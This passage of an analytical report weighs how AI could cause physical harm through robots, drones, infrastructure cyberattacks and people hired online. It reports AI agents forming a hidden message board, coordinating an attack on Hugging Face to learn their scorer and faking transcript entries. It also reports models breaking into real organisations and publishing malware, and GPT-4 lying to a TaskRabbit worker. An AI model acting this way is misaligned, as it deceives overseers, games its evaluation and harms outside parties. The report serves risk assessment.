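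Ordinary cars with network connections are far more common, and some have been open to attack. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep on an American motorway from miles away, with the driver's agreement. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the same weakness. An attacker who exploited such a flaw could cause crashes in many cities within minutes, but could not use the crashed cars again.

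Military drones can destroy much more for their size. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A typical one carries one to three kilograms of explosive and flies for 10 to 20 minutes. One pilot usually controls it by radio or optical fibre. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

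These drones can strike far from home if people carry them close to the target first. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 from lorries parked near air bases in several parts of Russia. It said they hit 41 aircraft, though American officials estimated about 20. The strikes took minutes, but preparing them took 18 months and required people to smuggle the drones, rent premises and hire drivers. This is the closest real example of an attacker quietly positioning weapons and then using them all at once. Russia continued the war, which shows that a strike of this kind doesn't necessarily defeat a country.

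| Machine | Number | Control from a distance | Time without people | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | 5 million in service | Possible where the factory's network allows it | Up to a month in unusually well-prepared factories | Lift up to two tonnes or so within a few metres |
| Humanoid | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months of 2026 | Common, often with a human operator | About two hours per charge for a G1 | Carry a few kilograms |
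| Driverless car | About 3,000 at Waymo in early 2026 | The owner can send software and advice | Hours, until it needs charging | Carry passengers, block a road or hit something |
| Small attack drone | About 4.5 million planned purchases by Ukraine in 2025 | Usually one pilot per drone | 10 to 20 minutes in the air | Deliver one to three kilograms of explosive, once |

### Attacks that damaged or stopped machinery

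The best-known cyberattack on machinery is Stuxnet, a program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Its developers had started work by 2005, and in 2009 and 2010 it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers in more than 150 countries, but it is not known to have broken anything outside Natanz. Its developers had designed it to act only on equipment set up like that at Natanz.

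On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, after at least six months inside the companies' networks. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. The control computers took much longer to repair, so the companies ran the grid with less automation for months. A second attack in December 2016 cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for a little over an hour, and engineers again restored it by hand. Later analysis suggested that the attackers had hoped to damage equipment as the power came back, but the part of their software meant to do this failed.

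Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Such attacks continued in 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater services in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In France, hackers interfered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

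| Attack | Damage | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | About four years | Months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power | At least six months | Up to six hours for power, months for the control systems |
| Ukraine, 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv's electricity | Months | A little over an hour |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | A refrigeration system's compressors | Not public | Most of a week |
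| British gas-turbine plant, 2026 | Plant out of service | Not public | Four days |

Recovery was quickest where the equipment still worked and people could operate it by hand. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a November 2023 attack on a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. But Hammer also notes that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six, so the same connections that attackers use have left fewer people to take over manually.

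Manual operation would also work less well if many places failed together. The 2015 attack affected about 30 Ukrainian substations. If 20 crews each needed two hours per substation, including the drive, they could restore 30 in four hours, but 600 would take 60 hours, and by then backup batteries and fuel at other sites might have run out. An AI that could attack many substations at once might therefore cause much more lasting damage than the Ukrainian cases suggest, even if it did no more harm to each one.

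Few attackers have come close to that scale. In July 2026 an attack with signs of Iranian involvement reached the equipment of 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. In December 2025 attackers hit about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on the same day. The operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

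### Why there have been so few

One reason is that breaking a machine usually requires understanding it. In the Israeli case in the table, an intruder got into a food producer's refrigeration system and made it wreck its own compressors. The replacement compressors didn't match, so engineers had to rework the whole system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants. It could spread, but a coding mistake made it delete itself, and its developers had never finished the part meant to operate the equipment.

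Equipment also used to vary a great deal. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in Japan that until about 2021 a substation in Washington and one in Tokyo had different machinery and ways of communicating, so attackers had to design each destructive attack separately (Head Topics, *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*). This variety limited how far any one attack could spread, and standard equipment removes some of that protection. In the Aliquippa campaign, attackers compromised at least 75 American controllers of the same make.

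A third explanation is that most attackers had little reason to cause more damage. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and find that hurting people is bad for business. States may also hold back because their targets could retaliate in kind. The small number of destructive attacks is therefore weak evidence about an attacker without these reasons for restraint.

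Some states have prepared for attacks without carrying them out. US agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, as Hammer recounts. In the earlier worked example, people had a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret build-up. At that rate, the chance of staying hidden for five years would be less than 5%. Quiet access to computers is probably much easier to hide than a factory, so 5% a month is probably too high for that part of a plan. Volt Typhoon may instead have been one of a lucky few, since we don't hear much about intrusions that end after a week, but this seems less likely.

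### AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment

The clearest known case of AI helping an attacker look for industrial equipment was at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude found a gateway to the equipment that runs the waterworks, identified it as important and tried to get in, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. The attempt failed, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reached the controls.

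Claude found the gateway within hours of the break-in, which Dragos says would normally take considerably longer. It also cut days or weeks of programming to hours. But the techniques were already public, and Dragos found nothing new in how the AI attacked industrial equipment. The case is good evidence that AI can find the important machines for an attacker who doesn't know where they are. It doesn't show that AI can supply the engineering knowledge needed to break them, because the attack never got that far.

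In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small computers that open valves and run motors. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens controllers in American factories, power systems and waterworks. They judged that the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. They described no physical damage from this campaign, which is what one would expect if the attackers were still preparing.

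The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in a laboratory with real controllers, motors and a robot arm, unlike the simulated plant in the last section. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's goals, including taking over the arm and moving it, according to Help Net Security. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control area in just over 16 minutes. Security tools slowed the models down but often didn't stop them. The rules required a person's approval before anything moved, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI could cause serious damage before operators intervened. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that the danger is real.

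If these results hold outside the laboratory, the time needed to prepare an attack will probably fall faster than the time needed to recover from one. Breaking in is mostly computer work, while replacing a compressor requires a spare and engineers who can fit it. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure companies can't update everything at once. Updating old controllers often involves testing the change and scheduling it around the plant's operations.

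### AI agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Cotra and another METR employee, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

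Some agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a hidden message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent became an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their tasks were automatically scored.

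Hundreds of agents that were not meant to interact divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also tried to hide what they were doing. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. However, cooperation was unusually easy for these agents. Nearly all were copies of one model, and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* attributes only about 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were also all trying to fool the same scorer, so none had to trust a partner with different aims.

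METR describes no physical effects, but its investigators were asked about the agents' behaviour rather than the damage. They also used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI has said that the agents' intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, a period the investigation did not cover.

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used internally, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The reported effects were again only on computers. Simonovich calls the incidents at the two companies near-misses for infrastructure, and it is fair to ask what would have happened if one of the targets had run a power station.

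The message board grew from one agent to about 1,200 in days, as agents that were already running found it and OpenAI launched more for its tests. Nobody had to build, deliver or charge a machine for each new agent, as they would for each new robot. But these agents had little use for force because their aims concerned a test score. The absence of physical damage is therefore better evidence of their aims than of what 700 capable agents could do after breaking into a site with machinery.

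### Software that gives people work

In March 2023, OpenAI published an early example of a model asking a person to do a task for it. During safety tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it claimed to have poor eyesight. The example shows that a model could deceive someone it was hiring, but researchers had set up the situation and operated the website for it, and the task took only a few clicks on a screen.

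RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise physical errands to people. Many people signed up, but when Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services, he found that the jobs were mostly publicity for AI companies. A site like this makes it easy for an agent with money to hire somebody, but so far there is little sign that agents regularly use RentAHuman for work that anyone needs done.

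Ride-hailing and delivery companies already use software to direct millions of drivers and couriers to their next job. The workers rarely speak to a manager and may not know why they got a particular job. Someone who took over such a system could send many people to places of their choosing. But the software assigns ordinary trips, and a driver who received a strange order could ignore it. The company could also stop paying, and most of the workers would then presumably stop working.

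Some people will do illegal and dangerous work for a stranger online. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their 20-year-old organiser, Dylan Earl, had agreed online with Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, to arrange the fire, and he recruited others to help. A human wrote the recruiter's messages to Earl, but an AI could have written them. The attack took a few people one night and caused about £1 million of damage. British police caught Earl and the men who had set the fire. He was sentenced to 17 years in prison, so anyone planning another fire would have needed to recruit someone else.
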